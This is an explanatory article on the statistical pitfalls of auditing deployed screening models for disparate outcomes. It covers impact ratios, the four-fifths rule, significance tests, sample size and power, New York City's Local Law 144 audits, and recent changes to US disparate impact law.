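# Statistical pitfalls in auditing deployed models for disparate outcomes

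## What an audit for disparate outcomes is and where it stands in law

An audit for disparate outcomes is a statistical examination of the decisions a deployed model has made about people. The auditor compares how often members of different groups, usually defined by race, sex or age, received the favourable outcome. If the rates differ, the auditor asks whether chance could explain the gap, how large it is, and whether another model could have avoided it. Employers, lenders, insurers and tax authorities all use models that can be audited this way. The method developed in American employment law in the 1970s, where it was applied to written tests and diploma requirements, and most of its vocabulary still comes from there.

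A hypothetical employer screens résumés with a model. In one year 2,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply, and the model passes 600 of the White applicants and 210 of the Black applicants on to a recruiter. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, which here is 30% for White applicants and 21% for Black applicants. The *impact ratio* divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which gives Black applicants 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. A *disparity* is any gap between groups, and an auditor can state it as a ratio or as a difference, in this case nine percentage points. The choice matters because one measure can change while the other stays the same. If the employer tightened the model until it passed 3% of White applicants and 2.1% of Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would shrink to 0.9 percentage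 points. American employment practice relies on the ratio, largely because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

### Effect and intent

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentionally treating people differently because of their group. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, gives the example of a rule that women cannot be police officers. *Disparate impact* is the disadvantage that a neutral-looking practice causes a protected group, whatever the intent behind it. It can be unlawful if the practice has no adequate justification.

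The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had a significant relation to success in the job, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, still applied to the requirements. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the case's history before attacking the law that later developed from it.

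The legal distinction roughly matches a distinction between two methods of testing. To find out whether a model reacts to race as such, a tester can run a *paired test* by giving the model two résumés that differ only in a group signal, such as the name, and comparing the answers. An audit of logged decisions instead examines outcomes for real applicants. Each method can miss problems that the other would reveal. A model that is not given names may still mark down long gaps in employment, and if such gaps are more common in one group, the log will show a disparity that swapping names would not reveal. A model that does mark down Black-sounding names can still show equal selection rates in the log if the Black applicants in that pool happened to be better qualified. The log records what happened to people, but real applicants differ in many ways besides their group, so selection rates alone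 do not reveal why a gap arose. The log also has to contain each person's group. Where it does not, auditors often fall back on inferred race, which is a label or a set of probabilities derived from data such as name and address.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known test of how this law applies to hiring software. A Black man over 40 with a disability brought the case in 2023 after more than 100 rejections. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed on 22 June 2026, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, but only the tests bear directly on disparate impact.

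### The three steps of a case

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case under the statute now has three steps. The burden of proof shifts to the other party from one step to the next, and each step raises its own statistical question.

The complaining party must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, and selection rates are used as evidence at this step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-White workers and the better jobs mostly to White ones. The Supreme Court refused to accept the make-up of the workforce as proof, because many innocent causes can produce an imbalance, and required the workers to identify the specific practice responsible. Congress later revised other parts of the decision but kept this requirement. For a screening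 model, the statistical question is therefore whether selection rates differed between groups of people the model screened by more than chance would explain. A gap that already existed among applicants, or that a recruiter added afterwards, comes from some other practice.

If the complaining party succeeds, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. In statistics, her question is one of validity. The most direct evidence is a correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. But an employer sees the performance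 only of those it hired, who mostly scored well. Even a useful model may show little correlation with performance within that narrow range of scores, and any correction depends on assumptions about the people the employer turned away.

If the employer also succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its purpose equally well with less disparate impact. Such a *less discriminatory alternative* used to be hard to produce because someone had to devise and validate a new test. With a model, it may only require retraining with different settings, and the search for alternatives has become a technical subject. The statistical question is whether the alternative model really has a smaller gap and performs as well as the original.

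### Chance, p-values and confidence intervals

All of those questions depend on estimates, and estimates carry *sampling error*, the difference, due to chance alone, between the rate an auditor observes and the rate the model would show over an unlimited run of similar applicants. Sampling error usually matters even when a log holds every decision. A complete log gives last year's rates exactly, but the dispute is usually about how the model tends to treat people, and last year's applicants are only one sample of those who might have applied.

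A *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true rates were equal. For the employer with 3,000 applicants, it is below one in a million. If a smaller firm uses the same model on 200 White and 100 Black applicants, and the model passes 60 and 21 of them, the selection rates are again 30% and 21% and the impact ratio is again 0.70, but the p-value is about 0.10. By the common convention that a p-value must fall below 0.05, the first employer's gap has *statistical significance* and the second's does not, although the model may be doing exactly the same thing in both places. A p-value of 0.10 also does not mean that the model has a 10% chance of being fair, because the calculation assumes equal rates and so cannot measure how likely they are.

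A *confidence interval* is often more informative, because it shows the range of true gaps with which the data are reasonably compatible. The method behind a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. For two groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂ and with n₁ and n₂ applicants, the usual approximation for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

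For the large employer, this gives a gap of between 5.8 and 12.2 percentage points. For the small one, the range is −1.2 to 19.2 points, which includes a slight advantage for Black applicants, no gap, and a gap twice the observed size. The small employer has too little data to establish whether there is a gap, so its result is not evidence of equal treatment.

### The federal retreat and the states' reply

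Since 2025 the Trump administration has been withdrawing federal agencies from disparate impact enforcement, but the text of Title VII has not changed. Executive Order 14281 (23 April 2025, per the National Law Review) directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate impact liability. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, it also directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that governs recipients of federal money.

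On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The bureau reasoned that this Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not itself permit tests based on effects. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports consumer advocates' objection that discrimination would become much harder to challenge just as lenders come to rely on AI. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that lenders still may not choose a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for a protected trait, and that the Fair Housing Act and state lending laws may still impose liability for effects. Because the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, a mortgage model is more exposed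 to such liability than one that prices car loans.

The main development in employment law was an opinion issued on 9 June 2026 by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The opinion targeted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978 and which explain how an employer can validate a test that has a disparate impact. The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who is liable for uneven effects will be tempted to make decisions by race to even them out. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office reasons that it therefore also forbids the government to press private employers into doing so. To save Title VII from that objection, the Office reads disparate impact only as a way to detect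 hidden intent to discriminate.

On this reading, all three steps change in the employer's favour. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job related from the start, and only a practice with no plausible relation to the job can create liability. The complaining party must show, from the first pleading onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap. An alternative must match the original in both cost and effectiveness, and the employer wins if its merits are reasonably debatable. Statistics can still serve as one piece of evidence of intent.

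The worry about incentives has some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had itself discriminated, because it lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. An employer that acts on a weak audit can therefore face liability of its own. But the Court managed the conflict without abandoning disparate impact. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former federal equal-employment officials object that the Office's opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority resolved the matter. The presumption that a test is job related is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress overrode *Wards Cove* to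 make the employer prove its justification.

The opinion does not have the force of a court ruling, but CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* says it will probably make claims filed with the EEOC harder to win. In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states argued the opposite position, that civil rights law covers unjustified effects as well as intent, and that neither the President nor an agency can use a memorandum to rewrite a law that Congress or a state has enacted. They agree with the Office that examining effects can expose concealed intent, but disagree about disparities that nobody intended. A model that learned its patterns from past data is likely to produce disparities of this kind.

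The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the guidelines' interpretive part, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed withdrawal had reached the White House for review by October. The guidelines remain in place until a final rule appears in the Federal Register. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that even after a withdrawal, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over disparate impact, and employers would have lost the official method of proving their defence. A separate proposal may matter more to auditors because it would end the duty to keep the records they need to analyse selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

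## Choosing which decisions, people and outcomes to count

An auditor must decide what to count before testing whether a gap is real. Suppose the hypothetical employer with 2,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants has a more detailed log. The model passed 600 White and 210 Black applicants. From these, a recruiter interviewed 300 White and 126 Black applicants, then hired 60 and 25. The job requires a licence, which 500 White and 400 Black applicants lacked, and the model passed none of them. Halfway through the year, when half of each group had applied, the vendor replaced the model with a new version. The model also gives every applicant a score, which the auditor can examine directly. Each line below is a defensible summary of the same year.

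| What the auditor counts | White | Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the model, of all applicants | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Interviewed, of all applicants | 15% | 12.6% | 0.84 |
| Hired, of all applicants | 3% | 2.5% | 0.83 |
| Passed by the model, of licensed applicants | 40% | 35% | 0.88 |
| Passed by the new version, of second-half applicants | 30% | 27% | 0.90 |
| Scored above the median, of all applicants | 51% | 48% | 0.94 |
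| Scored in the top 300, of all applicants | 12% | 6% | 0.50 |

### New York City's formulas

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, settles only some of these choices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.5 can comply by posting the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

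The formulas appear in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes the usual selection rate, the share of a category's applicants who moved forward. For a tool that scores people, the auditor computes

scoring rate = people in the category who scored above the whole sample's median / people in the category

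The auditor converts either rate into an impact ratio in the usual way for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. This gives 23 ratios if no category is excluded.

### Stages and denominators

"Moved forward" is ambiguous when a person acts on the tool's output. The department's example counts women whom an employer selected for an interview after using the tool, so the rate may include a recruiter's choices. The hypothetical employer's recruiter interviewed 60% of the Black applicants the model had passed and 50% of the White ones, a ratio of 1.2. Ratios multiply from stage to stage, so including the recruiter's choices raises the ratio from the model's 0.70 to 0.84. A disparate impact claim under Title VII has to identify a particular practice, so the figure for the model alone is usually the relevant one.

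Small gaps can also multiply into a large one. If an employer uses two tools in sequence and each has a ratio of 0.85, neither looks alarming, but the ratio for passing both is 0.72. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 US enforcement actions and lists such cascading bias among five problems that need more research.

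Audits of early and late stages also measure different losses. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes tools from the vendor Pymetrics whose recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a human will review. A gap in these recommendations is a gap in the chance of being reviewed, and some of it may not carry through to hiring. Counting hires is closer to measuring what applicants care about, but the counts are so small that two more Black hires would raise the hypothetical employer's ratio from 0.83 to 0.90.

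The choice of denominator matters just as much. If the licence is a genuine requirement that the employer applies separately, the model did not affect the unlicensed applicants, and 0.88 is a fair description of its effect. But if the licence requirement is itself a source of disparity, leaving those applicants out hides that disparity. For example, an audit of Duke Power that counted only applicants with diplomas would have missed the disparity caused by the diploma requirement.

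Local Law 144's selection rate counts everyone who applied, which suggests that 0.70 is the figure to use. However, the department defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so the rate leaves out people whom a recruiting tool never invited to apply. The ratios also exclude people whose race or sex is unknown, and the auditor only has to report how many there were.

### Reference groups and small categories

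The department illustrates the scoring rate with a tool that rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". Half of the Black applicants score above the median, compared with 64% of Hispanic and 37.5% of White applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.78 if the auditor divides their rate by the Hispanic rate, as the rule requires, and 1.33 if the auditor divides it by the White rate.

Dividing by the highest observed rate tends to exaggerate disparities in small samples, because the highest rate is partly due to luck. If seven groups of 20 people all had a true rate of 50%, the highest observed rate would average about 65%, and a group with an observed rate of exactly 50% would then have a ratio of 0.77. An auditor could avoid this by naming the reference group in advance, but might then overlook a group that the model really does favour.

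Auditors have not agreed on the reference group even under a written rule. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the reference.

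In a very small category, one selection can change the impact ratio substantially, so the rule lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's selection-rate example, which covers 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

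The 2% threshold is based on a category's share of the data, but the reliability of its ratio depends on how many people it contains. In a log of a million applicants, a category with 1.9% of the data has 19,000 people, and the auditor may omit its ratio even though the data would be enough to estimate it precisely. In the culture-fit sample, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so they are included. Three of them scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. Wright and colleagues (2024) found in *Null Compliance* that published audits left out 20% of impact ratios because of the threshold, mostly for Indigenous groups. The auditor must still publish an excluded category's size and rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

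### Periods and versions

The old version of the hypothetical employer's model passed 15% of Black applicants and 30% of White ones, a ratio of 0.50. The new version's ratio is 0.90, so the employer's ratio of 0.70 describes neither version. The old version's ratio is the relevant one for someone who applied in the spring, but an employer deciding whether to keep the tool needs the new version's ratio, for which it has only half the data.

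Local Law 144 lets an employer leave particular periods out of the audit as long as it discloses the choice, according to Cen and Alur (2024) in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Employers must also publish the date of the tool's first use, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of audits. Some 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 report. Without version numbers, the researchers often could not tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a change in the tool.

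### Where to cut a score

A scoring rate depends only on how many applicants score above the median, but an employer with thousands of applicants may read only the top tenth. At the hypothetical employer, 1,020 White and 480 Black applicants scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.94. Among the top 300 scorers, 240 were White and 60 were Black, which gives a ratio of 0.50. If the recruiter reads only those 300 files, Black applicants are half as likely as White applicants to have their files read, and an audit that follows the city's formula will not show this disparity.

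A difference in spread alone can make the impact ratio change with the cutoff. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50, but with standard deviations of 10 and 8. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio at that cutoff is 1. Above 70, the shares are 2.3% and 0.6%, so the ratio is 0.27. The opposite error is also possible, when a gap in the middle of the distribution disappears at the top.

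Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff because employers set their own thresholds, and they recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores. This is good advice for a vendor whose customers use different cutoffs. A single employer knows its cutoff, so its auditor should report the ratio at that cutoff first. If the recruiter works down a ranked list until the vacancies are filled, there is no fixed cutoff, and the auditor has to reconstruct how far down the list the recruiter got.

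With so many defensible choices, someone who makes them after seeing the results can pick the most flattering combination. Researchers have called this "discrimination-hacking", after p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. The best protection is for the auditor to record the choices before computing anything and to publish the results of the main alternatives beside the chosen figure.

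### Which audits become public

The published audits are also a selected sample, because employers largely decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those a person reached. Two employers using the same model can therefore have different duties. The law firm Fisher Phillips observes that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions.

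In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The shares were similar among the 267 employers with openings in New York, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

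These numbers do not give a rate of violation, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may use one that falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this condition "null compliance". Their sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than warehouse or retail jobs.

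Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits that researchers found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This testimony is anecdotal, but companies have a clear incentive to withhold low ratios. Posting one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the penalty for posting nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if the city acts.

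Modest selection of this kind can badly distort the public record. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit, and 40 of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 25% of those 40 employers publish their audits and 90% of the other 60 do, the public sees 64 audits. Only 10 of these (16%) contain a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all the audits commissioned.

Gerchick and colleagues report at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is much higher than nine in 386, or 2.3%, largely because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 40% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Neither the 2.3% nor the 53% covers tools whose audits were not published.

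The city has done little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff placed test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so even the larger count excludes employers that posted none.

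The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full but declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, even though applicants who do not know that a tool exists are unlikely to complain about it. Enforcement may still tighten. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

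### Data that the company supplies

Even an honest auditor relies on what the employer or vendor provides. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial interest in either, but Cen and Alur point out that it doesn't specify how auditors gain access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect. If a vendor exports only completed applications, or only data from customers it considers typical, the auditor may be unable to tell. Comparing monthly counts of people in the export with those in the employer's own applicant records is a useful check.

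The rule normally requires historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. These may come from several employers, and pooling them can hide a gap at any one employer. An auditor may use test data instead if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule does not define how much is enough, and its wording is confused because statistical significance is a property of a measured gap, not of an audit. An even-handed tool would rarely show a significant gap, however much historical data the auditor had.

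Test data can be worthless for detecting disparities. Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data, while the source was unclear in the rest. In one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Scores drawn at random in the same way for everyone will show no disparity beyond chance, even if the tool produces disparities among real applicants.

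Independent researchers depend on the same goodwill. The Pymetrics study, which covered more than 4 million applications, was possible only because the vendor volunteered its data under an agreement that protected the researchers' independence. Lichtenberg reports that the researchers worry the disparities they found could discourage other vendors from volunteering theirs.

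## Testing a gap: the four-fifths rule and statistical significance

After deciding what to count, an auditor uses the log to calculate each group's selection rate. The rates almost never match exactly, so auditors usually use the four-fifths rule or a significance test to decide whether a gap deserves attention. The rule depends only on the ratio of the rates, while a significance test also depends on how many people the log covers, so the two often give opposite answers.

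### A rule of thumb from the 1970s

The rule first appeared in guidance from California's regulators in 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official explanation for the figure of 80%, but they quote an account of two compromises made in the drafting. Some drafters favoured a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on the midpoint. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to run one. Under the rule, staff would have no reason to run a significance test unless the ratio fell below 80%.

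In 1978 federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule into the Uniform Guidelines. The EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to choose among them. The preamble to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) describes the rule as a practical device for directing attention to serious discrepancies, and "not a legal definition of discrimination".

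The guidelines, as they still stood in the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024), contain exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can count as adverse impact if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 might not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period or at the results of the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer kept no records and its workforce has fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

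Some employers asked the agencies to make statistical significance the basic test. The agencies refused, mainly because most employers do not hire enough people for any one job to make such a test useful. That made sense in 1978, but it does not apply to a model that scores hundreds of thousands of applicants.

Because the four-fifths rule ignores sample size, it can flag chance differences in small samples and miss real disparities in large ones. Suppose a model selects 30% of each group in the long run. If an auditor examines 50 people per group, chance alone will put the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one below 0.8 about 45% of the time. With 5,000 people per group, this will almost never happen, but the rule will also almost never flag a true ratio of 0.85, however strong the evidence of a disparity.

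Courts have treated the rule as optional, a pattern Raghavan and Kim trace through several decades of cases in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court remarked that the rule had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". Some courts have accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough to open a case, while others have refused to when samples were small. A ratio above 0.8 does not automatically clear an employer. Raghavan and Kim also note that the EEOC's 2023 guidance on hiring software, *Title VII and AI*, warned against substituting the rule for a significance test.

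Software developers have been less careful. Watkins and Chen looked at seven fairness toolkits, which data scientists use to check their models, and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Under Aequitas's documentation, any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 counted as fair, even for measures such as the false positive rate, to which the guidelines never applied the rule. Audit-AI, from the hiring vendor Pymetrics, described the rule as a legal requirement. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn did not suggest the threshold, but the researchers came across a data scientist who could not find a threshold there and used the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

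### The z-test and Fisher's exact test

The standard significance test for two selection rates is the two-proportion z-test. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The denominator is the standard deviation the gap would have if both groups had the same true rate, so z is the gap measured in standard deviations. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The chi-squared test, which also appears in many court cases, gives the same p-value for two groups unless the analyst adds a correction for small samples.

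Courts often round 1.96 to "two standard deviations". The practice goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about a Texas county that had summoned 339 Mexican Americans for grand jury service when random selection would have produced about 688. The Supreme Court observed in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations". The shortfall was about 29 standard deviations, so the Court did not need to choose between two and three. The choice matters in closer cases, because two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of 0.046 and three to 0.003.

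The z-test and the four-fifths rule can give opposite results, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a model selects 10 of 20 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.60, but the gap of 20 percentage points has a standard deviation of 19 points, so z is about 1.0 and the p-value is 0.30. Selecting one more Black applicant would have raised the ratio to 0.80. In the second case, a model selects 60% of 10,000 White applicants and 57% of 10,000 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.95, but the standard deviation is only 0.7 points, so z is about 4.3 and the p-value is about 2 in 100,000. An auditor using only the four-fifths rule would pursue the first case and drop the second, while an auditor using only the z-test would do the opposite.

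The z-test uses the normal curve as an approximation, and the approximation is poor in small samples. A common guideline is to avoid it if equal rates would lead one to expect fewer than five people in any category. In the first case, equal rates would lead one to expect 4.3 Black selections, so Fisher's exact test is safer. The auditor takes the totals as given: 30 applicants, of whom 10 are Black, and 13 selections. If someone drew the 13 names from a hat, the probability of drawing exactly k Black applicants would be

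C(10, k) × C(20, 13 − k) / C(30, 13)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The probability of drawing three or fewer Black applicants is 0.26. A two-sided test also counts the results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one, here six or more Black applicants, which brings the p-value to 0.44.

The choice of test can decide a borderline case. In *Disparate Statistics*, Tobia (2017) imagines a drug test given to 45 White and 55 Black applicants, with a p-value of 0.049 from Fisher's test and 0.079 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's test usually gives the larger p-value when both are two-sided, so the 0.049 may come from a one-sided test, which considers only gaps that disadvantage Black applicants. A one-sided test roughly halves the p-value, and an auditor who chooses it after seeing which group did worse effectively doubles the rate of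 false alarms.

### Counting acceptances or rejections

If a model accepts 99% of one group and 97% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, and the gap looks negligible. But the model rejects 1% of the first group and 3% of the second, so members of the second group are three times as likely to be rejected. As Watkins and Chen point out, computing the ratio requires deciding which outcome counts as positive, and the opposite choice generally gives a different ratio. When acceptance is common, the four-fifths rule is very hard to fail. If the model accepts 99% of one group, the ratio for the other stays above 0.8 until the model rejects its members about 21 times as often.

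When a process is very selective, the four-fifths rule can flag a small absolute gap in selection rates. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the first employer fails the rule, although its gap is half a percentage point and the second employer's is 17 points.

The z-test gives the same p-value whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections, because the difference and its standard deviation are the same size either way. The *odds ratio* is also stable. The odds of acceptance are 99 to 1 in one group and about 32 to 1 in the other, which is a factor of about three, and the odds of rejection differ by the same factor.

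A dispute over whether to compare passing rates or failure rates arose when the Boston police tested officers' and applicants' hair for drugs between 1999 and 2006. More than 99% of White people and more than 98% of Black people tested negative, according to Quimbee's summary of *Jones v. City of Boston*. Seven of the ten Black plaintiffs were officers who had lost their jobs after testing positive for cocaine (Kayatta, 2014). The plaintiffs relied on failure rates, but the trial judge preferred passing rates and noted that the Black rate was at least 97% of the White rate. The judge reasoned that a focus on failure "eludes the point of the Four-Fifths Rule", which refers to selection (quoted in Califano and Kappelman, 2012). This follows the wording of the guidelines, but officers who could only lose their jobs had good reason to care about the failure rate. An auditor of a model that accepts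 nearly everyone should publish the ratios for both passing and failure rates.

### How many people an audit needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table applies the formula to a true impact ratio of 0.8.

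| Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
| 30% | 24% | 860 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The requirement rises steeply because a ratio of 0.8 is a difference of ten percentage points in the first row and only a fifth of a point in the last. The four-fifths rule concerns ratios, and a given ratio is harder to detect when selection rates are low. Raghavan and Kim note that a fixed difference, by contrast, is easier to detect near 0% or 100%, so distinguishing 0.1% from 5.1% takes less data than distinguishing 50% from 55%.

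The size of the smaller group usually limits an audit's ability to detect a gap. Even with an unlimited number of White applicants, an audit would need about 190 Black applicants to detect the gap in the first row. The small employer from the first section, with 200 White and 100 Black applicants, would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gap between 30% and 21%.

An employer that wants to find no gap could exploit this by auditing each office separately, or by auditing hires instead of the model's recommendations. To guard against this, the auditor can calculate the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect before looking at the results, and publish it with them. Readers will interpret a finding of no significant gap differently if they know that the audit could not have reliably detected an impact ratio above 0.5.

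### Intervals for the ratio

An auditor can also calculate a confidence interval for the impact ratio. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose distribution is closer to a normal curve. If R is the impact ratio, p₁ the higher rate and p₂ the lower one, the limits of the 95% interval are

R × exp( ±1.96 × √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ] )

| Selected from each group | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
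|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 and 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.21 to 1.70 |
| 20 of 50 and 17 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.51 to 1.42 |
| 60 of 200 and 21 of 100 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.45 to 1.08 |
| 600 of 2,000 and 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 5.2 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 and 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The second row is the most misleading. Its data are compatible with a model that selects one group half as often as the other, but an audit that reported only verdicts would record two passes, because the ratio is above 0.8 and the gap is not significant. The last row also passes the four-fifths rule, but the auditor can rule out any ratio below 0.93. The fourth row clearly shows a gap, which is probably larger than the rule allows, though the interval just reaches 0.80.

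The method is approximate, so an auditor should use an exact one for samples as small as those in the first row. It also fails if the model selected nobody from one group, because the formula then divides by zero.

### Whether a small gap matters

With enough data, almost any model will show a statistically significant gap, because two groups seldom have exactly the same true rate. A gap between 60% and 59% becomes significant at about 18,500 people per group. The guidelines' phrase "in both statistical and practical terms" implies that some gaps are too small to count but doesn't specify how small.

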